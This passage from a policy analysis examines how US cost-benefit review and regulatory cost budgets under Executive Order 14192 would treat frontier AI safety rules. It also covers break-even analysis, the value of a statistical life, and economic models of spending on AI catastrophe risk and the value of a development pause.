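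Some official estimates leave out benefits no matter how many years they cover. If Congress wrote the $300 million rule into a bill, CBO would report that the rule's cost exceeded the $214 million mandate threshold in its first year, but not that the rule would avoid $200 million in expected losses each year from year 3. A state fiscal note would show only what the state spends on its own staff.

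Executive Order 14192, which also reinstated the 2003 circular, goes further by limiting the costs that agencies may impose. *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Federal Register, 2025) requires an agency that proposes a new regulation to identify at least ten existing ones to repeal. The total cost of new rules, minus the savings from repeals, had to be "significantly less than zero" in fiscal year 2025. In later years, the director of OMB gives each agency a cost allowance.

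In *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192*, Clark (2025), then the acting head of OIRA, told agencies to count only effects that they have traditionally classed as costs. If a safety rule lowers medical bills and the agency has always classed that as a benefit, the savings don't reduce the rule's cost in the budget. The same would presumably apply to hospitals' savings from prevented cyberattacks.

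For the budget, agencies normally assume that a rule lasts forever and discount its costs at 7%. The rule in the worked example therefore costs $300 million + $50 million / 0.07 = $1,014 million, before conversion to its 2024 equivalent. The next table shows how the horizon affects the same rule at 7%, with and without its benefits.

| Horizon | Costs alone ($ million) | Costs and benefits |
|---|---|---|
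| Two years | −390 | −390 |
| Five years | −505 | −47 |
| Ten years | −651 | +392 |
| Forever | −1,014 | +1,481 |

A longer horizon makes the rule look better in a cost-benefit analysis because it includes late benefits. A cost budget excludes benefits, so a longer horizon only adds costs and makes the rule look worse.

If the Commerce Department issued this rule under the FRONTIER Act, it would have to offset $1,014 million of costs and take ten deregulatory actions. Agencies can carry over surplus repeals from earlier years, but Commerce doesn't seem to have started with many. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs' *Regulatory Reform under Executive Order 14192* credits it with nine deregulatory actions in fiscal year 2025 and savings that round to zero. Unless the department has accumulated more since, it would have to find new repeals or ask OMB for a transfer from another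 agency. The Treasury, for example, recorded $128.6 billion in savings that year.

The executive order exempts national security regulations, but Clark's guidance defines them narrowly. To qualify, a rule's main direct benefit must be to national security, and if the rule is binding, OIRA must also agree that the agency has "good cause" to skip public notice and comment. The FRONTIER Act would require notice and comment, so a rule under it probably wouldn't qualify.

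The bill's 180-day deadline would help more. When Congress requires a rule by a fixed date, the agency can issue it before finding the offsets, although it must find them as soon as practicable afterward. This exception may not cover provisions that Congress left to the agency's discretion. The department also couldn't lower the figure by attributing the cost to the statute, because Clark told agencies to measure rules under a new law against conditions before that law.

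An order suspending a model might also count toward the budget, because the guidance includes administrative orders that impose costs and have the same effect as a significant regulation. An official could then have to account for the cost of suspending the model without any procedure for estimating the catastrophic harm that the suspension might prevent.

### Are cost budgets justified?

A government's ordinary budget also counts only spending. It doesn't subtract the value of a new road from the cost of building it, because legislators weigh that value when they decide how much to spend. A regulatory budget could work the same way if officials considered benefits when setting each agency's allowance. Agencies would then have to choose the rules that achieve the most for a given cost.

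Reviewing rules one at a time can also miss their combined burden. Each of twenty reporting duties might pass its own cost-benefit test, while together they take up the time of a company's best safety engineers. OIRA says its budget accounting differs from an ordinary analysis because the budget covers all rules rather than one. A duty to find ten repeals gives agencies a reason to go back and remove old requirements, which they otherwise have little reason to do. Frontier developers could benefit if this led regulators to drop outdated tests before adding new ones.

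Agencies also leave out many costs. Crews (2023), in *OMB Circular A-4 Leaves Out Most of the Regulatory Costberg*, argues that they often ignore the costs of individual rules, always ignore the total, and can't quantify most regulatory costs. Crews wrote for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns for less regulation, and the claim that agencies always ignore the total is hard to defend. But evidence on innovation gives the complaint some support. An agency can easily overlook an app that nobody launched or an AI company that nobody founded, because no one is there to report the loss.

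These are good arguments for measuring total costs but weaker ones for excluding benefits, especially when the limit is below zero. If Commerce offset the $1,014 million rule by repealing older rules with the same cost and $3 billion of benefits, the budget would show no change, even though the public would lose those benefits.

The agency would also get credit under the budget for repealing the frontier rule itself. If it repealed the rule after two years, developers would already have spent the $300 million on set-up, so under Clark's guidance the agency couldn't count that as a saving. But it could count the remaining yearly costs, worth 50 / 0.07 = $714 million. The public would lose benefits worth 200 / 0.07 = $2,857 million, which the budget doesn't count.

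OIRA's accounts for fiscal year 2025 also leave out the benefits that the repealed rules would have provided. They list 646 deregulatory actions, five regulatory ones and $211.8 billion in savings. That total depends on a few large items. *2025 The Year in Regulation*, a separate count by the think tank American Action Forum, puts net savings from the year's final rules at nearly $130 billion and attributes much of that to two rulemakings.

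Supporters can answer that the budget is only a second test, because Clark's guidance still requires agencies to weigh benefits under Executive Order 12866 and to issue a rule only if its benefits justify its costs. The first Trump administration ran a similar budget under Executive Order 13771, which called for two repeals for each new rule, until President Biden revoked the order on his first day in office. Shapiro argues in *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* that the order essentially discarded a framework that had existed for 36 years.

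Its practical effect seems to have been smaller than that. Three of the five agencies the Government Accountability Office reviewed in 2021 reported that the budget hadn't forced them to postpone any rules already underway. Eight of the nine deregulatory actions it examined would probably have happened anyway. But the Coast Guard set aside 13 projects. The current order requires ten repeals instead of two, so its effect may be larger than the earlier experience suggests.

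### Benefits without a dollar figure

Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe from past cases, so an agency may be unable to put a convincing dollar value on preventing one. Under federal guidance in Circular A-4, agencies should state effects in dollars where they can, count them in other units where they can't, and describe those they can't quantify. A rule can pass review based on benefits that the agency has only described, if officials judge them important enough.

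Courts have also accepted that agencies cannot always quantify a rule's benefits. When a financial regulator required firms to report data that could help prevent a crisis, a federal appeals court ruled in 2013 that the law "does not require agencies to measure the immeasurable." The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who used to run OIRA, thinks courts should uphold, for example, a rule that costs $600 million and reduces the risk of a financial crisis by an unknown amount, though he would prefer the agency to work out how much risk reduction would justify the cost. The benefits of a rule against AI catastrophes would be similarly hard to quantify.

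An official who reads a summary table will see a precise cost next to a blank where the benefits should be. EPA, for example, has stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, although it says it still considers them. The Regulatory Review's *Benefit-Cost Analysis Under Threat* rejects that reassurance, arguing that declining to put a dollar value on large benefits "is not a neutral choice." The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that usually wants less regulation, is also critical. Its *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* objects that EPA reported businesses' costs and savings in dollars without matching figures for the deaths and hospital stays that a weaker rule would allow.

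Researchers have studied the effects of air pollution on health for decades. If an agency can treat that evidence as too uncertain to use, it could dismiss estimates of AI risk far more easily. The weight given to unquantified benefits therefore depends partly on whether the officials in charge want the rule, because they can choose to describe a possible catastrophe at length or leave it out.

A range would be more informative than either. Legal Planet's *Is This the End of Cost Benefit Analysis* (2026) recommends ranges for uncertain environmental benefits and argues that leaving them out entirely may be unlawful. In the ten-year example, suppose experts agree only that the rule cuts the yearly chance of the $100 billion loss by between 0.02 and 0.5 percentage points. At a 7% discount rate, the rule's net value would be between −$547 million and $1,957 million. Leaving out the benefits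 gives −$651 million, which is below the bottom of that range.

### Could a cost-benefit review stop a frontier AI rule?

A US rule could fail for cost-benefit reasons at the agency that writes it, at OIRA or in court. Until recently, none of the three was a serious obstacle.

Agencies often write the analysis after they have settled on the rule, so it has little influence on what they decide. Cecot and Hahn examined 167 economically significant rules from 2015 to 2018 and found that only 37 had an analysis that quantified at least some costs and some benefits. Agencies also have wide freedom to choose their models and assumptions, so they can usually produce an analysis that supports the rule they want. Producing one would be harder for a frontier AI rule if it were justified by harms decades away, because OIRA is less used to such arguments.

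OIRA can ask for changes or return a rule, but it rarely blocks one. Agencies withdraw about 6% of rules during its review, not always because of the analysis, and OIRA returns fewer than 1%. It has sometimes been stricter, as in 2001 under President George W. Bush, when it sent back 14 rules with public letters explaining what was wrong. When the president wants a rule, OIRA's roughly 50 staff are unlikely to stop it on economic grounds.

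Reviewers have more influence over a rule's details. If an agency submits a careful analysis of a narrow technical rule, reviewers can point to a cheaper version, such as one that requires yearly tests instead of quarterly ones. A vague analysis gives them much less basis for suggesting alternatives. An agency that carefully estimates a rule's benefits could therefore face more pressure to weaken it than an agency that only describes them, although the careful analysis would also make the rule easier to defend.

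Opponents challenge most major rules in court, and about 30% of the challenged rules fail. Most of these cases turn on legal authority or procedure. When judges examine the economics, they ask whether the agency's choices were "arbitrary and capricious," and an agency can usually satisfy them by giving a reasonable explanation for each choice. For example, it could justify applying a standard discount rate to benefits but would struggle to justify applying none. Courts can also require some proportion between costs and benefits. Legal Planet quotes the Supreme Court's ruling in *Michigan v. EPA* that it isn't rational to impose billions of dollars in costs for a few dollars of benefits. A frontier AI rule with no estimate of benefits would be more vulnerable to that argument than one with even a wide range.

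Judges have become less deferential. In 2024, the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. *Chevron* didn't govern how courts review economic analysis, but its end may encourage judges to question agencies' assumptions more closely. Some judges also depart from precedent, which makes any single case hard to predict.

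Most of this evidence predates Executive Order 14192, so we can infer little from it about a rule that passes its own cost-benefit test but exceeds the agency's cost allowance. Unless Congress set a deadline, the Commerce Department would need either enough room in its allowance or written approval from the director of OMB to issue a rule, even if the expected benefits were several times the cost.

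## How much risk reduction would justify a requirement's cost?

An agency that can't estimate how much a rule will reduce the risk of a catastrophe can still calculate how much the rule would have to reduce that risk to justify its cost. The agency needs only the rule's cost and a dollar value for the catastrophe. Officials then judge whether the rule is likely to achieve that reduction. For very large catastrophes, the required reduction is so small that almost any rule seems to pass, and the decision depends mainly on the officials' judgment.

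### Putting a dollar value on a catastrophe

The expected harm from an event is its probability times the loss if it happens. A rule that lowers the yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss from 0.1% to 0.08% therefore reduces expected harm by $200 million a year.

If the loss includes deaths, US agencies convert them to dollars using the value of a statistical life. Despite its name, this figure measures what people would pay for small reductions in their risk of death, not what any particular person's life is worth. Suppose people would pay an average of $1,300 each to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Ten thousand of them would pay $13 million in total, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life would be $13 million.

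Economists estimate the value of a statistical life by asking people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death or by observing their choices, such as how much extra pay they accept for dangerous work. Shulman and Thornley report in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that US agencies rely mainly on wage studies. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million. Allowing for some growth in prices and incomes since then, $13 million is a reasonable round number. At that value, a catastrophe that killed a million people would be a loss of $13 trillion, excluding property damage.

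### The break-even calculation

OMB tells agencies to carry out a "threshold" or break-even analysis when a rule has important effects that they can't express in dollars. For a rule against a catastrophe, the formula is:

required cut in yearly probability = yearly cost / loss

A requirement that costs $200 million a year breaks even if it cuts the yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss by 0.02 percentage points, or 1 in 5,000. If the catastrophe would instead kill a million people, a reduction of 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000, is enough.

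Whether a rule could reduce the risk that much depends on how large the risk was to begin with. The table shows what share of the initial risk the $200 million requirement would have to remove to justify its cost.

| Yearly chance without the rule | Share to remove, $1 trillion loss | Share to remove, a million deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 0.15% |
| 0.1% | 20% | 1.5% |
| 0.01% | Can't break even | 15% |
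| 0.001% | Can't break even | Can't break even |

If the yearly chance of the $1 trillion loss is below 0.02%, even a perfect rule costs more than it saves.

The formula assumes that costs and benefits arrive in the same year. When benefits start later, the required risk reduction also depends on the time horizon. At a 7% discount rate, the requirement in the previous section's ten-year example would have to cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion loss by 0.22 percentage points to break even over five years, but by 0.12 points over ten.

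### Rules that fail or overlap

Suppose officials expect the $200 million requirement to cut the yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss from 0.10% to 0.07%. That cut is worth $300 million a year, which is more than the requirement costs. If the requirement works only half the time, the expected cut is 0.015 percentage points, worth $150 million, which is less than it costs. To break even, it would have to cut the chance by 0.04 points whenever it worked, or by 0.003 points for the catastrophe with a million deaths.

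A requirement can also work as planned and add little because another rule already does the same job. Suppose an existing rule prevents half of these catastrophes, leaving a 0.05% chance of one each year. The new requirement would prevent 30% of them on its own.

| What the new requirement catches | Extra cut in yearly chance | Yearly benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Only failures that the existing rule misses | 0.03 points | $300 million |
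| 30% of whatever failures remain | 0.015 points | $150 million |
| Only failures that the existing rule already catches | 0 | 0 |

State and federal audits of the same safety framework are probably closer to the bottom row than the top. An analyst who compares each audit with a world without any AI law will credit several audits with preventing the same catastrophe.

### Break-even analysis in homeland security

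The US Department of Homeland Security often uses break-even analysis because terrorist attacks are too rare and varied to forecast reliably. The National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018) describes the department's analysis of a proposed rule on ammonium nitrate, a fertilizer that has been used in bombs. Officials estimated the harm done by the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, then calculated how often similar attacks would have to happen for the program to pay for itself. TSA's *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management* (2024), a proposal for yearly cybersecurity assessments and audits at certain pipeline and rail companies, also includes a break-even analysis. This proposal resembles frontier AI laws more closely than the fertilizer rule does, because those laws include similar audits.

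Because a single past attack poorly represents everything terrorists might do, LaTourrette and Willis (2007), in *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, used an insurance model that covers dozens of types of attack on several thousand targets. They applied it to a rule on the documents people need to enter the United States by land. The model's standard estimate of expected terrorism losses was $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year, so the rule had to reduce total risk by 7% to 13% to break even. If the true risk was half as large, the required reduction was 14% to 26%. LaTourrette and Willis warn that a break-even analysis shows only "what a regulation needs to achieve, not what it actually will achieve."

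Measuring against the total risk also helps an analyst account for attackers who change their plans. The National Academies point out that a terrorist who can't get bomb-making chemicals might use a vehicle, a gun or a knife. Similarly, a criminal shut out of one company's AI model might switch to a model from a developer the law doesn't cover. The rule would then prevent only the extra harm the criminal could have done with the first model.

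Break-even analysis can also count against a program. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, calculated that American spending on domestic security had risen by more than $1 trillion over the decade after the September 11 attacks. To justify the increase, the new measures would have had to stop 167 attacks a year that would each have done $1 billion of damage, or nearly one every two days. Mueller and Stewart concluded that the spending was excessive.

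They also criticize a scoring system that Homeland Security used to decide which sites to protect. It gave a site up to 80 points for its vulnerability and the consequences of an attack, then added up to 20 points for the likelihood of one. A site that nobody would ever attack could therefore get a high score. Expected harm avoids this mistake because it multiplies the loss by the probability of an attack, so it is zero when that probability is zero.

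### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

Break-even analysis tests one rule at a time. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Stanford economist Jones (2025) asks how much a whole country should spend to prevent human extinction by AI. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He concedes that 4% may not have been the right amount.

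In his model, people divide their income, y, between consumption, c, and reducing the risk, x. They choose x to maximize

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u(c) is the satisfaction they get from consumption now, δ(x) is the chance of extinction at the end of a dangerous period, V is the value of the life they would have afterward, and β discounts that value because it comes later. Spending reduces the risk with diminishing returns:

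δ(x) = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−αx)

The risk starts at δ₀, and spending can remove at most a share φ of it. The number α measures how effective the spending is.

| Input | Main case | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk without spending (δ₀) | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of that risk that spending can remove (φ) | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of the removable risk eliminated by one year's GDP (ξ, which determines α) | 50% | 0–99% |
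| Value of a life | $10 million, or about 180 years of consumption | $5 million–$15 million |
| Length of the dangerous period (T) | 10 years | 5–20 years |
| Weight on future generations | None | None |

In the main case, Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. With an initial risk of 0.5%, the best share is 8.3%. If people also care about one future generation as large as the present population, it rises to 29.5%. Across 10 million simulations with varying inputs and no weight on future generations, the average is 8.1% of GDP, and about 65% of the simulations support spending at least 1%.

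In 33.1% of the simulations, the best amount is zero. This happens when even the first dollar removes too little risk to be worth its cost. Jones's approximate condition for zero spending is

ξ × T × W < 1

where W is what people would pay to eliminate all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the main case, W is 0.6, so the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. It falls below 1 if the initial risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, or if spending is a fifth as effective.

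### A problem with the units

The 15.8% result is hard to reconcile with Jones's own inputs. Spending that share of GDP each year for ten years would use 1.58 years of GDP and cut the risk of extinction by about 0.33 percentage points. Jones values the life people have left after the dangerous period at roughly 120 years of consumption, which equals GDP in the model. The cut is therefore worth 0.0033 × 120 = 0.4 years of GDP, about a quarter of what it costs.

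The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The equations measure spending against ten years of income, but the value of life against one year of consumption. With both in the same units, T drops out of the condition for zero spending. In the main case, the left side of that condition becomes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the best amount to spend is zero.

This doesn't mean that spending on AI safety is a waste, but the risk has to be higher to justify it. Solving the same equations with matching units and the other inputs unchanged gives these results:

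| Extinction risk over ten years, without spending | Best share of GDP |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0 |
| 1%, caring about one future generation | 2.7% |
| 2.4% | Just above 0 |
| 5% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 15.8% |

If the risk over the next decade were as high as the median estimates of 5 to 10% in surveys of AI researchers, very large spending would still be justified. But researchers who expect a catastrophe at some point may not expect it within ten years. Jones told Gilson (2026), who wrote about the paper for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

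Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar conclusion with a different model. They find that a planner acting for all of humanity would pay a lot to reduce even a small risk of extinction, and might prefer not to develop the most advanced AI at all if some risk remained. The planner might prefer to develop it despite the risk if there is no limit to the satisfaction people can get from growing richer, because a chance of enormous wealth can then outweigh the risk of extinction. Even then, the planner would pay a lot to make the technology safer.

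None of these totals is much help in judging a particular law. One percent of US GDP is about $280 billion a year, or 1,400 times the cost of the $200 million requirement.

### Shulman and Thornley's ordinary cost-benefit case

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if they give no weight to future generations. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and consider a ten-year package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. They estimate that it would cost less than $400 billion and reduce the chance of a global catastrophe during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They then calculate the benefit to the United States:

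- With a world population below 9 billion, each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe. A cut of 0.1 points in its probability therefore lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
- Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
- At $7 million per life, the low end of the Transportation Department's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
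- If the benefit arrives only after ten years, its present value at a 7% discount rate is $646 billion.

The package passes the cost-benefit test even though most of these assumptions are unfavorable to it. Shulman and Thornley consider a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points more realistic. With that reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

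"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" uses only ordinary cost-benefit analysis for a political reason. If the loss of all future generations counted as an overwhelming moral loss, a government would have to impose extreme costs on people alive today for tiny reductions in risk, and voters wouldn't accept that. Counting only the present generation's interests limits the spending.

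The weakest input is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining many versions of the world that fit current evidence and asking whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. That seems a low bar to them, but they don't derive the figure from the individual measures.

We can also learn little about the AI component from the package as a whole, because the AI measures could pass or fail a cost-benefit test independently of the rest. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in itemized costs, while most of the money goes to pandemic prevention. Under the same conservative values, spending $10 billion on the AI measures would break even if it cut the chance of a global catastrophe over the decade by about 1 in 65,000.

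### Can any rule pass if the loss is large enough?

At $13 million per life, a catastrophe that killed every American would be a loss of about $4,300 trillion. The $200 million requirement would then break even if it cut the yearly chance of that catastrophe by 1 in 21 million, a reduction too small for any test or expert to distinguish from no effect.

The calculation could justify two contradictory rules. One might require developers to publish their safety tests so that outsiders can find mistakes, and another might forbid publication so that criminals can't learn from the tests. Supporters of each could plausibly claim that their rule cuts the risk by 1 in 21 million. Mueller and Stewart quote the security analyst Bruce Schneier's complaint that worst-case thinking "can be used to support any position or its opposite."

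One reply is that the same arithmetic applies to a requirement's side effects. If a requirement could also raise the risk by 1 in 21 million, for example by taking engineers away from more useful safety work, its cost is no longer automatically justified. Its supporters then need evidence about how the requirement works to show that it reduces risk on net.

An analyst can also repeat the calculation for smaller losses. For a loss of $100 billion, the $200 million requirement has to cut the yearly chance of that loss by 0.2 percentage points to justify its cost. If it is likely to do that, the case for it doesn't depend on the risk of extinction. If it passes the test only when the loss is extinction, officials should know that before they adopt it. Even a requirement that passes may not be the best use of the $200 million, because spending it another way might reduce the risk more.

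### Does the value of a statistical life apply to catastrophes?

Studies of the value of a statistical life measure what people pay to avoid small risks of death, often around 1 in 10,000 a year. Their estimates are unreliable for large risks, because someone who would pay $1,300 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk couldn't necessarily pay $1.3 million to avoid a 1 in 10 risk. In Jones's introductory example, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. His full model partly corrects for this by counting each additional dollar given up as a greater loss when people have less left to spend.

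The problem is much smaller for a single rule. If a catastrophe would kill a million Americans and the rule cuts its yearly chance by 1 in 65,000, each person's yearly risk falls by 1 in 21 million. At $13 million per life, that is worth 61 cents per person a year, which people can easily afford. The analyst still has to extrapolate, but to risks about 2,000 times smaller than those in the studies.

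The method also treats a million deaths in one event like a million deaths in separate events. A disaster on that scale could overwhelm hospitals and governments and cause further losses, which an analyst would have to add separately. Shulman and Thornley suggest placing a higher value on preventing deaths from nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic. They note that the EPA and the UK Treasury have recommended a higher value for preventing cancer deaths than accidental deaths.

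### Losses without a stable average

Expected loss is a useful measure only if the largest losses are rare enough. Suppose the yearly chance of a $100 billion loss is 1%, and larger losses are less likely. The table shows how much each size of loss adds to the expected yearly loss, in billions of dollars, under three assumptions about how quickly the chance falls as losses grow.

| Each tenfold larger loss is | $100 billion | $1 trillion | $10 trillion | $100 trillion | Total | Share a $200 million rule must remove |
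|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 times rarer | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 1.9 | 11% |
| 10 times rarer | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 5% |
| 5 times rarer | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 15.0 | 1.3% |

If each tenfold larger loss is 20 times rarer, the total stays below $2 billion however many larger losses the analyst adds. If it is only five times rarer, a $1,000 trillion loss adds another $16 billion, and the total depends almost entirely on the largest loss the analyst includes. Statisticians call this second kind of distribution fat-tailed. Nobody has the data to tell which assumption is right for AI.

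In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman made a more general version of this argument about climate change. He showed that when people are unsure how likely the worst outcomes are, and those outcomes would leave them with almost nothing, the expected loss can be infinite. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis then can't determine how much to spend. The economist William Nordhaus replied that the result holds only under restrictive assumptions.

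An analyst can cap the loss, for example at the total value of all American lives. This makes the expected loss finite, but the answer may still depend on the cap, so the analyst can try several caps and report whether the decision changes. If a rule passes with a cap of $1 trillion, the dispute over fat tails doesn't affect that decision, because a higher cap would only strengthen the case for the rule.

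### Does a particular audit reduce the risk?

A country can have good reason to spend heavily on preventing AI catastrophes and still waste money on a useless audit. Jones's model takes the effectiveness of spending as an input, and break-even analysis only calculates how effective a rule has to be to justify its cost, so neither shows whether a particular rule works. A reviewer for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, found this problem in TSA's analysis of a security rule for large aircraft. The reviewer thought the break-even scenarios gave a good picture of the rule's possible impact. But the analysis had no theory connecting the rule to better security, and its only evidence was anecdotes about past terrorism, so the reviewer gave it 0 out of 5 for empirical support.

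Analysts can better estimate how much a rule reduces risk by dividing its effect into steps. Suppose an audit finds 40% of the serious safeguard failures that could lead to a catastrophe, and developers fix half of those in time. The audit then removes 20% of the risk. If the yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss is 0.1%, an audit requirement that costs $200 million a year breaks even. If auditors find only 20% of the failures, the benefit falls to $100 million a year.

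Regulators could measure some of these steps without waiting for a catastrophe. They could plant flaws in a test system and count how many the auditors find, then record how quickly developers fix real ones. A planted flaw may be easier to find than one that nobody has thought of, so the share found would probably be an upper limit on the share of real flaws that auditors would catch. The National Academies describe a similar method, the *fault tree*, which Homeland Security staff presented in 2011. It maps how existing defenses could fail, and experts estimate the probability of each failure.

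### Where could the probabilities come from?

The probability that remaining failures would cause a catastrophe is much harder to estimate. Insurers face the same problem with terrorism. The company behind LaTourrette and Willis's insurance model asks experts twice a year how likely attacks are and which cities, targets and weapons terrorists would choose. For AI, experts can't even list everything that might go wrong.

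*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to extend the list. One team writes detailed stories of possible AI catastrophes, including what causes them and what might stop them. Insurance underwriters, working independently, estimate the probability and cost of each story. Decision-makers combine the results, and the process repeats. Over time, this identifies possible events that nobody had imagined before. An analyst who relies only on past events will miss those that haven't happened yet, whether or not anyone has imagined them.

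Carpenter and colleagues take the US terrorism insurance program as their model. In 2024, the program asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive cesium over Atlanta, and specified the street corner, the time of day and the wind direction. But the questions they quote cover only the cost of the attack, not its probability. Underwriters would find the probability of an AI catastrophe much harder to estimate, since they have no claims to check it against. Detailed scenarios can also mislead them, because each added detail makes a scenario less probable but often more convincing.

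Experiments can supply part of the answer. Carpenter and colleagues describe a 2024 RAND study in which researchers played terrorists planning a biological attack, some with help from a language model. The model made little difference to the quality of their plans. This result covers only planning and is out of date for today's much stronger models, but regulators could repeat the study with each new model.

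For the overall probability, analysts mostly rely on expert opinion, which varies enormously. The table converts four figures into average yearly chances.

| Source | Estimate | Average yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, main case | 1% chance of extinction in ten years | 0.1% |
| Toby Ord, a philosopher | 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI in a century | 0.1% |
| Joseph Carlsmith, in a 2021 report | More than 10% by 2070 | More than 0.2% |
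| Gan's model at full speed | 75% chance of losing control over AI in 18 months | 60% |

The figures describe different events, and Gan's applies only to a period of extremely fast development. The yearly averages also hide changes in risk over time. Even estimates of the same event can depend on how the question is worded. Shulman and Thornley cite a warning that machine learning researchers' answers in one survey changed implausibly when the questions were worded slightly differently.

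Instead of choosing one of these numbers, a regulator can estimate how much of the risk a requirement is likely to remove, then report the lowest yearly risk at which the requirement pays for itself. For the audit that removes 20% of the risk of a $1 trillion loss, that minimum is 0.1% a year. If the audit removes only 5% of the risk, the minimum rises to 0.4% a year.

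## What is one more unit of safety effort worth under a fixed budget?

A regulator or developer with a fixed safety budget has to decide where the next dollar, chip or month would remove the most risk. The effect of one more unit is its marginal value, which can differ greatly from the average effect of the units already used. If a limit prevents further improvement, the gain from loosening it by one unit is the limit's shadow price. A limit that nobody has reached has a shadow price of zero.

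### Two measures under a spending cap

Suppose a developer has $5 million a year to spend on two measures, extra model testing and stronger weight security. Each successive $1 million removes less risk, because the developer does the most useful work first. The table gives invented figures for how much each $1 million lowers the yearly chance of a catastrophe, in chances per million.

| | 1st million | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
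|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | 50 | 30 | 18 | 10 | 5 |
| Weight security | 40 | 28 | 20 | 14 | 9 |

The developer does best by buying the five most effective items, which means $2 million of testing and $3 million of security. Together they remove 168 chances per million. If the cap rises to $6 million, the developer adds a third million of testing and removes another 18. The shadow price of the cap is therefore 18 chances per million for an extra $1 million.

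The total benefit of safety spending is a poor guide to the value of the next million dollars. The first five million remove an average of 34 chances per million, almost twice as many as the sixth million removes. Security has removed more risk in total than testing, 88 against 80, but the next million would remove more if spent on testing, so a developer that chose security for its larger total would get less benefit from the money.

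The developer can rank the measures without putting a dollar value on the catastrophe. If the loss would be $1 trillion, another $1 million spent on testing is worth $18 million, and another $1 million spent on security is worth $14 million. A different loss would change both values in the same proportion, so testing would still rank first.

A dollar value for the loss is needed only to decide how high the cap should be, and every cap implies one. A developer that stops at $5 million has spent its last $1 million to reduce the probability of the loss by 20 in a million, but won't spend another $1 million to reduce it by 18 in a million. That makes sense only if the loss is between $50 billion and about $56 billion. A regulator who expects a $1 trillion loss should want the developer to buy everything in the table.

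Ranking measures by risk removed per dollar can go wrong when one prevents small catastrophes and another prevents large ones, because the developer has to weigh the two kinds of harm against each other. It can also go wrong when a large purchase can't be divided. Suppose a $1 million measure removes 40 chances and a $5 million data center upgrade removes 150. The cheaper measure removes more per dollar, but a developer with $5 million that buys it first can no longer afford the upgrade.

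### What is a month of pause worth?

Time can be limited too. In Gan's model, the 12-month deadline limits how long the leading laboratory can pause development. The value of one more month of pause is

value of a month = m × A − w

- **m** is the safety knowledge that the laboratory gains in a month. A value of 0.086 means that the month's research removes about 8% of all later hazard.
- **A** is the hazard still ahead, which is the sum of the monthly hazards from now until development ends.
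- **w** is the hazard of waiting, which is the monthly danger of keeping the current model in operation while development stands still.

At the start, A is 1.386, which corresponds to the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, and w is only 0.002. If the laboratory keeps its usual 5% of computing power on safety research, a month of pause is worth 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117 of cumulative hazard.

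Each further month of a pause is worth less, because earlier months have already removed part of the danger. By Gan's equations, the first full month lowers cumulative hazard by 0.112 and the twelfth by 0.043. The first month lowers the chance of catastrophe by 3.0 percentage points and the twelfth by 2.5. This gap is proportionally much smaller because the same cut in cumulative hazard changes the probability more when the risk is lower. Analysts should therefore say whether a marginal value is measured in cumulative hazard or probability.

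If safety knowledge keeps its value and the first month of a pause lowers the risk, every later month lowers it too. The laboratory would then use all 12 months, and the limit would have a positive shadow price.

The date of the pause matters more than its length. A month of pause is worth less the later it begins, and from month 15.9 onward it makes a catastrophe more likely. By then the remaining hazard is 0.93, about two-thirds of its starting level, but the hazard of waiting has grown 35-fold to 0.08 a month. The laboratory would run a dangerous model for an extra month and learn too little to offset the added risk.

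The result also depends on what the laboratory does with its chips during the pause:

| Use of the chips during the pause | Learning, compared with the usual speed | Value of a month at the start | Value turns negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research chips move to safety | 2.16 times | 0.255 | Month 16.7 |
| Safety keeps its usual 5% | 1 | 0.117 | Month 15.9 |
| All chips serve customers | 0.5 times | 0.057 | Month 14.8 |

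### When is a later month worth more?

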